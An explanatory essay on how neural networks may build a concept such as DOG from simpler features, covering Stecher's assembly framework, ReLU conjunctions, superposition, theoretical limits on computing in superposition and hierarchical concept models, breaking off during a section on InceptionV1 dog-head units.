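# How neural networks assemble a concept such as DOG from simpler representations

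## What does it mean to say that a network's DOG is made of FLUFFY and BARKS?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, such as naming the animal in a photograph, by adjusting a large collection of numbers until its answers improve. Nobody writes a rule for recognising dogs into it. The usual explanation is that a trained network recognises dogs by building up from simple properties to complex ones, with early stages responding to edges and colours, later stages to fur, eyes or ears, and the final stages to whole animals. On this explanation, the network forms the concept DOG (capitals mark a concept inside a network, as distinct from the animal) from simpler concepts such as FLUFFY and BARKS.

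Saying that a network's DOG is "made of" FLUFFY and BARKS could mean that FLUFFY and BARKS activate DOG, that an observer could find them inside DOG, or that the network encodes how fluffiness and barking relate to dogs. An experiment can support one of these readings without testing the others.

### Units, layers and directions

A network consists of units, or artificial neurons, arranged in layers. For each input, every unit takes on a number called its activation. Each connection from a unit in one layer to a unit in the next has a weight, a number that sets how much the first unit raises or lowers the second. Roughly, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and stays at zero if the total is too low. Training changes the weights, which then normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every photograph. The weights therefore store what the network has learnt, and the activations reflect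 its current input.

When a network processes a photograph, the activations of one layer form a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. One can also treat this vector as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer. Quanta Magazine (2026) similarly describes AI models' representations of words and pictures as long lists of numbers that record how active each artificial neuron is. A representation is therefore a pattern of activity that carries information about something, such as the presence of a dog.

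A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks. In the simplest case a single unit does the tracking: its activation is high when there is fur in the picture and low otherwise. More generally, a feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's space, and a dot product measures how far an activation vector extends along that direction. Suppose a layer has three units, and the direction for FLUFFY is (0.6, 0, 0.8). A photograph of a sheepdog produces the activations (2, 0, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives

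2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

A photograph of a bald eagle produces (0, 3, 0.5), which is a longer vector, but its dot product with the FLUFFY direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is only 0.4 because most of the activation is in the second unit, which that direction ignores. When a feature occupies a single unit, its direction has a 1 for that unit and zeros elsewhere, so the dot product is just the unit's activation. A researcher can compute such a dot product from outside the network to check whether a layer represents fluffiness. A unit in the next layer with incoming weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8 computes the same number inside the network. Although the arithmetic is identical, a researcher's ability to read out a feature doesn't show that the network uses it.

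Researchers disagree over whether single units or directions are the better place to look for features. One unit in an early image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks store more features than they have units by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata instead blames ordinary and mostly fixable problems in the early models, and offers the working hypothesis that most single units can be understood as they are. The answer affects where an experimenter would start looking for FLUFFY, but it makes little difference to the meaning of "made of", since a unit is one direction among many.

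### Stecher's account of assembly

The example of FLUFFY and BARKS comes from a 2024 workshop paper by Philipp Stecher, *From birth to loss of representations in artificial neural networks*, which proposes a vocabulary for how representations appear, change and disappear in a network. Stecher reviewed work from psychology, philosophy, neuroscience and AI, and sorted the changes he found there into six processes. He ran no experiments, and he assumes rather than argues that networks have representations.

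Stecher takes a network's representation of DOG to be the elements that are active while the network predicts that a dog is present. A constituent is a distinguishable part of those elements. In his first example, DOG has the constituents HEAD, BODY and TAIL, and each corresponds to some of the active units in an idealised image-recognition network. In each process of change, what he calls a transformation mechanism takes the network from an "input structure", the representations it has beforehand, to an "output structure", the representations it has afterwards.

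DOG is formed by assembly, which Stecher defines as associating two or more previously unrelated representations to form a new one, of which they become constituents. In his diagram, FUR and BARKS are at first unconnected. Then a new node, DOG, appears above them, with lines running from it to each that the legend labels "part-of". (The text has FLUFFY where the diagram has FUR.) The constituents may be of any kind and may come from different senses. Stecher derives FLUFFY from sensorimotor data and BARKS from sound. A network that receives only photographs has no sound to derive BARKS from, so the example needs a network that also receives audio, or one that learns about barking from text.

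Stecher writes that "part of", the relation drawn in the diagram, may describe how FLUFFY and BARKS relate to DOG. He then classes the example with simple associations, which form because things tend to occur together in space or time. But his general definition of assembly also requires the new representation to include content about how its constituents are related, as when a system knows that people use a spoon to eat soup, or forms HUNTING from PREDATOR and BAIT by extracting what several observed chases have in common. He reports that AI networks have successfully combined images with language, but that how to assemble representations with propositional content, such as causality, remains largely an open question. The dog example therefore illustrates the weaker half of the definition, since a network that linked fur and barking only because they co-occur would fit the diagram without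 representing how the two are related.

Two of the other processes also produce new representations, and one of them can produce DOG itself.

| Process | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | FUR and BARKS, unrelated | DOG, with FUR and BARKS as constituents |
| Abstraction | DOG and CAT, each with BACKBONE | VERTEBRATE, with BACKBONE |
| Differentiation | AGENT, with GOAL and MOVES | DOG, with GOAL, MOVES and BARKS |

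Abstraction keeps what several representations share and drops the rest. In set notation, which Stecher does not use, the constituents of VERTEBRATE are a subset of those of DOG and of those of CAT. VERTEBRATE is more abstract because it has fewer constituents. It also covers more animals, since humans and amphibians have backbones too. Differentiation does the reverse by adding constituents. DOG inherits everything that belongs to AGENT and adds BARKS, which distinguishes dogs from other agents such as cats. Of the remaining processes, abstract primitives' integration and perceptual primitives' integration give a network its starting representations before training, and deletion removes representations or constituents.

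Researchers therefore can't tell how a network formed DOG by examining only the trained network. Even if they established that BARKS was a constituent of DOG, that result would be consistent with both assembly, in which BARKS existed first and was used to make DOG, and differentiation, in which the network first had something like AGENT and only later split off the agents that bark. Stecher expects both to operate at once. He assumes that as an image network learns DOG, it refines its abstract starting representations while it assembles edges and corners into a visual representation of the animal, and he cites earlier work on a network that distinguished animals from plants before it distinguished birds from fish. So "the network assembled DOG from FLUFFY and BARKS" is partly a claim about history, and only a record of the network at several points in training could confirm it.

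### What the framework leaves open

The largest gap, as Stecher acknowledges, is the transformation mechanism. He defines it as the causal operations that explain how an input structure leads to an output structure, but leaves those operations largely unexplored. In slides for a November 2024 workshop talk on the paper, Stecher (2024) marked the mechanism as out of scope and told his audience to expect a young set of ideas and a schema of input and output states, not a theory ready for empirical validation. The paper also has no mathematical model. Stecher calls formalisation an essential next step, along with mapping assembly and the other processes onto specific activity in real networks. He regards the six processes as complete, in the sense that they could lead from a set of primitives to any possible state, but grants that this completeness is only theoretical.

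Without a mechanism or a formal model, the diagram is hard to test, because it doesn't specify which measurement on a trained network would show whether a "part-of" line is present.

Stecher's framework assumes that different network architectures can consistently represent a prototypical form of information, but he concedes that the structures may vary widely with the learning mechanism, the layers and the data. The problem arises even within one architecture. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but reorders the entries in its activation vectors, so the old direction for FLUFFY no longer picks out fluffiness. A direction from one network therefore can't be interpreted in another until someone works out how the two spaces line up.

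To get round this, researchers often compare the distances between activation vectors instead of the vectors themselves. If two photographs produce similar activity in a layer, the distance between them is small, and the full table of distances describes how the layer groups its inputs without referring to any particular unit. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* applied this method to several copies of each of two architectures, trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. The copies of each architecture differed only in their random starting weights, and they performed almost equally well, with accuracies of 84.4 to 85.9 per cent for one architecture and 77.6 to 78.95 per cent for the other. The study compared the networks' tables of distances for 1,000 test images, 100 from each category. The tables diverged in the deeper layers, mainly because the networks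 arranged individual images differently within a category, while the centres of the categories lined up much better. Two such networks might place dogs similarly in relation to cats but differ in which dogs they represent as alike. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find a common inner structure of DOG, because a difference between fluffy dogs and smooth ones would be a difference within the category.

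Other results suggest that representations in different networks are comparable. Kapoor (2025) found that layers at corresponding depths in different networks resemble each other most, even when the architectures differ, both on a strict measure of the representations' overall shape and on one that compares the tuning of individual units. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis goes further. As Mineault (2026) summarises it in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, networks trained on large and diverse data tend to converge on the same representations, whereas those trained on poorer data each keep their own quirks. Mineault adds that a good deal of later work disputes how generally the hypothesis holds. Phillip Isola, one of the researchers who proposed it, told Quanta Magazine that the field is evenly split between people who find the idea obvious and people who find it obviously wrong.

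*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on which content recurs. It decomposes the object similarities in 162 vision models into a small number of dimensions and counts how often each dimension recurs across models. Some dimensions appeared in nearly all the models, and others only in particular ones. The near-universal dimensions were easier to interpret and depended more on conceptual properties of the images. Differences in architecture, training objective, training data, size and performance did not explain where they emerged. Stecher worried that architecture might determine what a network can represent. On this evidence, architecture matters less than he feared, but the assumption that models share content still holds for only part of what they represent.

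None of this yet concerns constituents, because two networks can place DOG at the same distance from CAT and WOLF while relying on different properties to do so. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of methods for such comparisons, also points out that representations that look similar can still lead to different outputs. Until someone compares networks at the level of FLUFFY and BARKS, we can't assume that a finding about what goes into DOG in one network holds for another.

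### Three claims behind one phrase

"DOG is made of FLUFFY and BARKS" can express three different claims. The first is causal, that activity for FLUFFY and BARKS produces the activity for DOG. The second is about containment, that the DOG representation has FLUFFY and BARKS in it, so that we can read them out of it. The third is propositional, that the network represents how FLUFFY and BARKS relate to dogs, for instance that dogs can bark.

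Let the network receive video clips with sound. One layer has two units, *f* for FLUFFY and *b* for BARKS, each of which is either 0 or 1. The next layer has a single unit, *d* for DOG, which switches on when at least one of the two is on:

*d* = 1 if *f* + *b* ≥ 1, and *d* = 0 otherwise.

The causal claim is true of this network. A clip of a silent furry dog gives *f* = 1 and *b* = 0, so *d* is 1, and forcing *f* to 0 changes *d* to 0. A clip of a hairless barking dog would show the same for *b*. But the containment claim is false. A silent furry dog, a hairless barking dog and a furry barking dog all produce *d* = 1, so neither a researcher nor a later layer of the network can tell from DOG's activation alone which of the three was in the clip. (An activation of 0 does imply that both inputs were off, but then there is no active DOG for them to be part of.) The propositional claim is also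 false. A single on-or-off number can't distinguish "dogs bark" from "dogs are often near things that bark", and the network could have the same weights in either case.

If we widen the second layer to three units, one for *d* and two that copy *f* and *b*, and count the whole pattern as the DOG representation, the containment claim becomes true, because a dot product with (0, 1, 0) returns *f*. This change doesn't help the propositional claim, because the pattern records that a dog, fur and barking are present together but not how they are related.

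Whether DOG contains FLUFFY and BARKS depends largely on what we count as part of DOG. Stecher includes all the active elements involved in the prediction, in any layer. By that standard, *f* and *b* belong to DOG even in the first version of the network because they helped to produce the answer, so the containment claim follows from the causal one by definition. But the standard also includes many other features. If most of the dogs in the training clips wore a lead, a lead detector would help with the prediction and would count as a constituent of DOG, just as BARKS does. The containment claim adds to the causal one only if DOG is a pattern at one place in the network, normally the activation vector of a single layer, and the question is what we can recover from that pattern alone.

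Containment can also hold when the causal claim is false. If we cut the connection from *f* to *d* in the three-unit layer but keep the copy of *f*, fluffiness can still be read from the layer, but it no longer influences whether the network detects a dog. Mallory makes a related, more general point in *Representation in LLMs*. The dimensions along which a medium can vary are distinct from those to which the operations that use it are sensitive, and one can keep adding dimensions of variation without adding operations that exploit them. A researcher who reads FLUFFY out of a layer has learnt that the medium varies with fluffiness. To learn whether the network uses that variation, she has to intervene, for example by setting the FLUFFY direction to zero (an ablation) and observing the effect on DOG. Even a successful intervention would leave the propositional claim open. To support that claim,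 she would need to find a difference inside the network between dogs that bark and dogs that hear barking, and show that the network's answers depend on it.

### The make-up of DOG and the joining of BROWN to DOG

In one passage, Stecher lists BROWN with FLUFFY and BARKS among the perceptions that come together under DOG. Including BROWN can be confusing because a network can also combine BROWN with a DOG concept it already has to get BROWN DOG, which is different from forming DOG.

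When a trained network processes a photograph of a brown dog, it has to combine its representation of BROWN, which also serves for tables and horses, with its representation of DOG, which also serves for white poodles. This combination has to last only while the network processes the photograph, and it requires no change to the weights. If FLUFFY contributes to DOG, however, that contribution is in the weights, so it is available for every photograph, including those of smooth-haired dogs, for which FLUFFY's activation stays low.

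BROWN and FLUFFY also play different logical roles. BROWN narrows DOG to a subset, the dogs that are brown. FLUFFY, as a constituent, helps determine whether DOG applies at all. Removing BROWN from BROWN DOG leaves DOG intact, whereas a network that lost FLUFFY might miss some dogs it used to recognise.

Stecher's definition of assembly covers both cases, since it allows ingredients of any kind and at any level of abstraction. A network that developed a lasting representation of BROWN DOG from BROWN and DOG would have assembled it, just as it might have assembled DOG from FLUFFY and BARKS. But the evidence for each is different. A network that correctly describes a brown dog on a white sofa has kept track of which colour goes with which object, but it could do so even if its DOG had no constituents.

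## How can a network combine several features into a new one?

A neural network builds new features mostly by repeating one small operation. A unit takes the weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

output = max(0, weighted sum + bias).

Engineers call this function a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Many recent networks use a smoother curve with a similar shape. The bias sets how strong the combined input must be for the unit to respond.

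### A DOG unit with two different biases

Suppose a DOG unit receives three features from a video clip with sound, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when absent. FLUFFY and BARKS each have a weight of 1, and MEOWS has a weight of −2.

| Features in the clip | Weighted sum | Output with bias −1.5 | Output with bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FLUFFY only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| BARKS only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
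| FLUFFY and BARKS | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| FLUFFY, BARKS and MEOWS | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we ignore meowing, the unit with a bias of −1.5 responds only when the animal is fluffy and barks, so it computes a conjunction. With a bias of −0.5, it responds when either is true, so it computes a disjunction. Both cases have the same connections and weights, so a researcher couldn't tell from a list of the features that feed into DOG which of the two the network had learnt.

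The cut-off at zero makes the conjunction possible. Without it, barking would raise the output by the same amount whether or not the animal was fluffy. With the cut-off and a bias of −1.5, barking adds 0.5 for a fluffy animal and nothing for a smooth one. A stack of layers without cut-offs would also be no more powerful than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

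The disjunction in the table gives a larger output for two features than for one. To get the same output in both cases, the network can subtract one unit from another: max(0, *f* + *b*) − max(0, *f* + *b* − 1) equals 1 whenever at least one of the two features is present. Subtracting twice the second term gives exclusive OR, which equals 1 only when exactly one feature is present. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports circuits for all three operations (AND, OR and exclusive OR) over high-level visual features in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network.

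In a trained network, activations also vary by degree. If FLUFFY is 0.9 and BARKS is 0.8, the unit with a bias of −1.5 outputs 0.2. But if FLUFFY can reach 1.6, an extremely fluffy animal that doesn't bark produces an output of 0.1, so the unit no longer requires barking. The unit acts as an "and" only while its inputs stay within a certain range. Outside that range, it adds up evidence, and a lot of one kind can make up for the lack of another.

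The negative weight on MEOWS is an example of inhibition. It is large enough to cancel fluffiness and barking together, so meowing keeps the unit off at either bias. This helps exclude cats, but it also keeps the unit off when a clip contains both a dog and a meowing cat, because the unit receives no information about which animal meowed.

### Bringing the features together

An image network usually has to account for where features are. For example, eyes and a snout suggest a face only if the eyes are above the snout. In a convolutional network, each feature has an activation at every position on a grid laid over the image. A unit in the next layer takes input from a small window of this grid, with a separate weight for each feature at each place in the window. The network applies the same weights at every position, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere in the image.

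A unit that detects a face might look at a window three cells high and one cell wide. From top to bottom, its weights for EYES are 1, 0 and 0, its weights for SNOUT are 0, 0 and 1, and its bias is −1.5. Eyes in the top cell and a snout in the bottom cell give 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the unit turns on. If the eyes and snout swap places, both are multiplied by zero and the unit stays off. If all six weights were 1, the unit would respond to eyes and a snout in any arrangement. Uniform weights would therefore work well for detecting fur, which has no top or bottom, but poorly for detecting a face.

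Olah and colleagues found weights of this kind in InceptionV1's curve detectors, which build on cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early detector to a later one. When the two respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later detector in effect adds up short stretches of curve at the positions they would occupy in a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later detector at the same positions. The network's units for dog heads and cars also depend on where the parts are.

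Most language models use another architecture, the transformer, in which the features to combine may start out at different words. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps an activation vector for each. In the sentence "The fluffy animal barked", FLUFFY might be active at "fluffy" and BARKS at "barked". A unit that reads one token at a time can't combine these features until attention brings them to the same token. For each token, the model scores that token and all the earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and mixes information from those tokens into the current token's vector in those proportions.

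A feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. Its hidden units work much like the DOG unit above, except that each active unit also adds a direction to the vector. Suppose the vector's four entries stand for FLUFFY, BARKS, MEOWS and DOG, and the vector at "barked" starts as (0, 1, 0, 0). If all the attention goes to "fluffy", it becomes (1, 1, 0, 0). A hidden unit with weights of 1, 1, −2 and 0 and a bias of −1.5 then outputs 0.5. If that unit's output direction is (0, 0, 0, 2), the layer adds (0, 0, 0, 1), and the vector becomes (1, 1, 0, 1), with DOG switched on. If only 0.6 of the attention had gone to "fluffy" and the rest to words that carried none of these features, the FLUFFY entry would have been 0.6, the hidden unit would have output 0.1, and DOG would have been only 0.2, just as if the evidence for FLUFFY had been weak.

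### Superposition and interference

In these examples, every feature has its own unit or vector entry. In superposition, the features' directions overlap, so activity for one feature partly registers as activity for another, which is called interference.

Suppose a layer with two units represents three features: FLUFFY with the direction (1, 0), BARKS with (0, 1), and WHEELS with (0.6, 0.8). A clip of a bicycle produces the activations (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6 with the FLUFFY direction and 0.8 with the BARKS direction, although the clip contains neither fur nor barking. A DOG unit with a weight of 1 on each unit and a bias of −1.5 receives 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1 and only just stays off. If the bicycle has a sheepskin saddle cover, the activations are (1.6, 0.8), and DOG outputs 0.9. A fluffy, barking dog produces (1, 1) and an output of only 0.5.

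Better weights can't remove this error. The WHEELS direction is 0.6 times FLUFFY plus 0.8 times BARKS, so any weighted sum that returns 1 for FLUFFY and 0 for BARKS must return 0.6 for WHEELS. A more negative bias would exclude the bicycle, but it would also exclude the dog.

Interference is much weaker in a large layer. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically about 0.03, positive or negative. The combined error in reading FLUFFY is typically about 0.1 if ten other features are active, but about 1, as large as the signal itself, if a thousand are. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active for any one input. Olah and colleagues point out that a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. They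 found that InceptionV1 spreads a car feature over units that mainly detect dogs, and suggest that this saves units with little interference as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

Superposition also makes a combination harder to find. In the two-unit example, a researcher who recorded only the first unit would see it respond to both fur and wheels. If she measured how strongly each feature's direction drives DOG, she would get 1 for FLUFFY, 1 for BARKS and 1.4 for WHEELS, and might conclude that WHEELS was the main component of DOG. An experiment would support this conclusion, because activating WHEELS does push DOG towards its threshold. That causal link is real, but it exists only because the features share the same two units. The problem grows with the number of meanings per unit. Olah and colleagues note that if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight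 between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### How much a network can compute in superposition

Storing overlapping features is easier than computing new ones from them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear separability, the usual standard for whether a later layer can use a feature, isn't enough. FLUFFY is linearly separable if every fluffy clip scores higher along some direction than every clip that isn't fluffy. FLUFFY and BARKS can both be separable while no fully connected ReLU layer makes "fluffy and barks" separable, because the gap between the scores of clips with a feature and those without it can be arbitrarily small compared with the variation within each group.

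Their stricter standard requires a readout that comes within a small error ε of the right answer for every input. If *a*(*x*) is the activation vector for input *x*, and *f*(*x*) is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it isn't, there must be a vector *r* such that

|*r* · *a*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| < ε.

One further layer can combine two features that meet this standard with a small enough error. Training a linear classifier to separate fluffy clips from smooth ones tests only the weaker standard, so the result doesn't show that the network could use the same information to build DOG.

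Hänni and colleagues then consider a layer that has to compute, for every pair of *m* features, whether both are active. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. A single unit can handle one pair by computing max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which equals "*x*₁ and *x*₂" for inputs of 0 and 1. Their construction uses far fewer units than one per pair. Each unit receives a random subset of the features with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging the units that receive both "fluffy" and "barks" gives a readout of "fluffy and barks".

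Suppose there are four such units, and each also receives a different extra feature (WHEELS, MEOWS, GRASS or SNOW). When a fluffy dog barks indoors, all four output 1, so their average is 1. When a silent sheep stands on grass, the unit that receives GRASS has two active inputs and outputs 1, while the other three output 0. The average is then 0.25 instead of 0. With forty units, only one of which received GRASS, the error would be 0.025.

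If each input has its own unit, the number of units this method needs for a given accuracy grows only as a power of the logarithm of *m*. If the inputs are in superposition, the paper's abstract gives about *m*^(2/3) units and its theorem gives about √*m*, ignoring logarithmic factors. All three grow far more slowly than the number of pairs, roughly *m*²/2.

In a layer like this, no single unit represents "fluffy and barks". Hänni and colleagues prove that even an untrained layer with random weights, if it is wide enough, almost certainly represents all the pairs to within ε, as long as its inputs are sparse and each has its own unit. Reading a combination out of a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network learnt it. A researcher would also have to check that she couldn't read it out before training, or that later layers use it.

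*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that, for a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise conjunctions, a network with *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. Doubling the neurons therefore raises this limit a little less than fourfold. If the network only had to represent the features, their number could grow exponentially with *n*.

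The difference comes from what the weights have to specify. To store DOG, a layer needs only a direction that doesn't overlap much with the others. To compute DOG, its weights must also record that the inputs are FLUFFY and BARKS and not, say, FLUFFY and MEOWS. There are a huge number of possible lists of combinations, and the weights must contain enough information to pick out one of them. This argument holds for any activation function or pattern of connections, and a version of it holds even if the network sometimes makes mistakes. (A layer that computes every pair escapes the limit because it doesn't have to specify any. The weights that read from it make the selection.)

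Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit and makes no errors on sparse inputs. When each input contributes to only a few outputs, the network assigns each output a set of neurons, called its channel, and sends the relevant inputs there. The channels of different outputs partly overlap. They report that later work found small networks learning the same technique through gradient descent, the usual training method.

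Errors can build up from layer to layer in a deep network. Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct these errors, and show that a network of width *d* can then simulate a logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Adler and Shavit get the circuit's width closer to *d*² by applying a threshold after each stage. In the sheep example, a threshold of 0.5 would reset the false 0.25 to 0 before another layer could use it.

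These constructions use fully connected layers and on-or-off features, and most of the results describe how the numbers grow as networks become very large. They show that a network could assemble many concepts in overlapping groups of units, but not that trained networks do so, apart from the small networks just mentioned.

### Concepts with several levels of parts

DOG may have parts that have parts of their own. *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts* (Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn, 2019) analyses this case with a simplified model of the brain in which a neuron fires if its weighted input reaches a threshold and otherwise doesn't.

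They define a concept hierarchy as a set of concepts arranged in levels. Level 0 contains the basic concepts, which the network receives as input. Every concept above level 0 has exactly *k* children, all on the level below, and no two concepts share a child. With *k* = 3, for example, DOG on level 2 might have the children HEAD, BODY and LEGS. HEAD has EYES, EARS and SNOUT, BODY has CHEST, BACK and BELLY, and LEGS has THIGHS, PAWS and CLAWS.

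A useful network should recognise a dog even when some parts are out of sight, so the definition of recognition includes two fractions, *r*₁ and *r*₂, with *r*₁ no larger than *r*₂. A concept at level 0 has support if it is present in the input. A concept at a higher level has support at fraction *r* if at least that fraction of its children have support at *r*. The neuron for DOG must fire if DOG has support at *r*₂ and must not fire if DOG lacks support at *r*₁. If DOG has support at *r*₁ but not at *r*₂, the neuron may or may not fire.

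The network that meets this definition has the same structure as the hierarchy, with one neuron for each concept, in the layer that matches the concept's level. Connections from children to parents have a weight of 1, all others have a weight of 0, and the threshold is (*r*₁ + *r*₂)*k*/2. With *r*₁ = 1/2, *r*₂ = 2/3 and *k* = 3, the threshold is 1.75, so a neuron fires when the neurons for at least two of its concept's three children fire.

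Whether DOG fires depends on how the visible parts are grouped as well as how many there are. Suppose a picture shows eyes, a snout, paws and claws. These make HEAD and LEGS fire, which together make DOG fire, although only four of the nine basic parts are visible. Another picture shows the whole head, a chest and a thigh. It contains five of the nine parts, but HEAD is the only child of DOG that fires, so DOG stays off.

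For this reason, a single layer can't replace the two. A DOG neuron that read the nine basic parts directly, with equal weights, would have to fire at a total of four but not at a total of five. Unequal weights don't help. If the nine weights add up to *W*, then some set of four parts that should trigger DOG has a total weight of at most 4/9 of *W*, and some set of five that shouldn't has a total of at least 5/9 of *W*. No threshold can make the neuron fire for the first set but not the second.

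Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn prove this for any *k* if *r*₁ and *r*₂ are close enough. (After rounding *r*₁*k* down and *r*₂*k* up to whole numbers of children, the condition is *r*₂² ≤ 2*r*₁ − *r*₁².) One layer for each level above the inputs is always enough. Their proof that this many layers are necessary covers only two levels, because their extension to deeper hierarchies relies on an assumption they consider too strong.

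The network can also learn these weights from examples. When a concept is presented in training, one neuron in the appropriate layer updates its connections by Oja's rule, which strengthens those from active inputs while keeping the weights from growing without limit. Weights from the concept's children approach 1/√*k* and the rest approach 0. The proof assumes that training presents each child enough times before the parent, so it doesn't show whether a network would learn the children first without that ordering.

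The model leaves out much of what DOG would need. Because concepts can't share children, FLUFFY couldn't belong to both DOG and CAT. A sequel, *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts II* (2023), allows some overlap and adds feedback from higher layers to lower ones, which can slow recognition because activity has to pass up and down the hierarchy. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn also describe their concepts as the "and" of their children, and leave "or" concepts and relationships such as causality to future work. The propositional claim would therefore be false of a network built to their design.

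### Several neurons for each concept

With only one neuron for DOG, the network would lose the concept if that neuron failed. Lynch (2025), in *Multi-Neuron Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Spiking Neural Networks*, gives each concept *m* neurons and assumes that each neuron works with probability *p*, independently of the others. In the simplest version, every neuron for a child connects to every neuron for its parent. The threshold becomes *r*₂*kmp*(1 − ζ), where ζ is a margin for bad luck. For a concept on level ℓ that has enough support, the probability that too few of its neurons fire is at most

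(*k*^(ℓ+1) − 1)/(*k* − 1) × exp(−*mp*ζ²/2).

The first factor counts the concept and everything below it, and the second is an upper bound on the chance that a given one of them loses too many neurons. In Lynch's example, *k* and ℓ are both 4, each concept has 320 neurons, 31 in 32 neurons work, and ζ is 1/4. The formula gives a failure probability of about 2 per cent. (Lynch approximates the count of 341 concepts as 256 and gets 1.6 per cent.) Otherwise, at least 233 of the 320 neurons fire.

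This protection makes the network less precise. Allowing for dead neurons lowers the threshold, so a network with few failures could reach it with too few parts. Lynch therefore requires *r*₁ to be no more than *r*₂*p*(1 − ζ). In the example, if DOG must fire when 80 per cent of its children have support, it is guaranteed to stay silent only when support is below about 58 per cent. Other versions of the model remove some connections between layers, or replace some of them with connections within a layer.

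Lynch's networks represent each concept with a separate group of neurons. Because these groups don't overlap, they use hundreds of neurons per concept, whereas superposition uses less than one. *Using Single-Neuron Representations for Hierarchical Concepts as Abstractions of Multi-Neuron Representations* (2024) proves that two such networks, one densely connected and one sparsely, work correctly by showing that they implement simpler networks with one neuron per concept. At least in these models, this justifies the common simplification of saying "the DOG neuron" to mean the whole group.

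### Recovering a concept from damaged input

Instead of using a threshold to decide whether enough parts are present, a network can compare the candidates and choose the best match. *A Mathematical Analysis of Hierarchical Hopfield Models* (Heydenreich, Hirsch and Löwe, 2026) studies this method in an associative memory, a network that stores patterns and retrieves them from partial cues.

Their model stores "strokes", which are small patterns of active input units, and "concepts", which are sets of strokes. For example, the letter F consists of one vertical stroke and two horizontal ones. To retrieve a concept, the network first switches on every stroke that shares enough active units with the input. It then counts how many of each concept's strokes are on and selects the concept with the highest count.

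Suppose DOG and CAT have ten strokes each and share six. A damaged input switches on eight of DOG's strokes and one that doesn't belong to DOG. DOG scores 8, while CAT can score at most 7, from the six shared strokes and the stray one. DOG still has the higher score, even though the first step missed two strokes and added a wrong one. In general, retrieval succeeds if the number of correct strokes that survive is greater than the number shared with the closest competitor plus the number of stray ones.

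Because the second step tolerates mistakes, Heydenreich and colleagues can guarantee retrieval with a larger stock of strokes than if the first step had to identify all of them correctly. The hierarchy doesn't by itself improve how storage capacity grows with the size of the network. When concepts have different numbers of strokes, the score also needs a correction. Without one, a concept with all of DOG's strokes and ten more would tie with DOG on a perfect picture of a dog. The researchers either subtract a penalty for size or divide the score by the concept's number of strokes.

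Their guarantee only partly covers damaged input. The condition on surviving and stray strokes applies whatever caused the mistakes, but the theorems that estimate how often mistakes occur assume that the input is intact. They therefore don't establish how much of a picture one could erase before the network chose CAT over DOG. A drawback of choosing the best match, rather than using a threshold, is that the network always selects some concept, even when the input contains no strokes.

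### What happens to the parts

None of these methods requires DOG to preserve information about the features that activated it. With on-or-off inputs and a bias of −1.5, the original DOG unit responds only to animals that are fluffy and bark, so its activity implies that both features are present. But its output is the same for every dog it detects, so a later layer can't use it to distinguish a fluffier dog from a less fluffy one. With graded inputs, DOG can be active even when only one feature is present. An output of 0.2 could come from FLUFFY at 0.9 and BARKS at 0.8, from the reverse, or from FLUFFY at 1.7 and BARKS at 0.

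Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn's DOG neuron also fires the same way whichever sufficient set of parts activates it. The Hopfield model finishes by outputting the name of a concept, without restoring the missing strokes. In a simple convolutional network, each layer computes new activations, so information about fluffiness reaches later layers only if some unit passes it on.

A transformer is more likely to keep the parts, because its layers add to each vector instead of replacing it. In the earlier example, the vector at "barked" ended as (1, 1, 0, 1), from which a later layer could still read FLUFFY and BARKS as well as DOG. FLUFFY and BARKS remain because no layer removed them. The DOG direction, (0, 0, 0, 1), contains neither, so a later layer could subtract FLUFFY, leaving (0, 1, 0, 1), without changing the activation for DOG.

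## Have such combinations been found inside trained image networks?

Researchers have found units in trained image networks that respond to dogs' heads and take input from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. They have also shown that a network gets worse at naming the object in a photograph when they switch off units connected with that object. Both results fit the idea that a network assembles DOG from parts, but neither quite tests whether the units for the parts cause the response to the whole dog. Testing that would require silencing the units for one part, such as the snout, and measuring how much the response to the whole dog falls.

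### Dog heads and cars in InceptionV1

In the best-known example, from 2020, Olah and colleagues examined the connections between units in InceptionV1. This network was trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and it developed many units that detect features of dogs. One group of these units, spread over four layers, detects a dog's head whichever way it faces.

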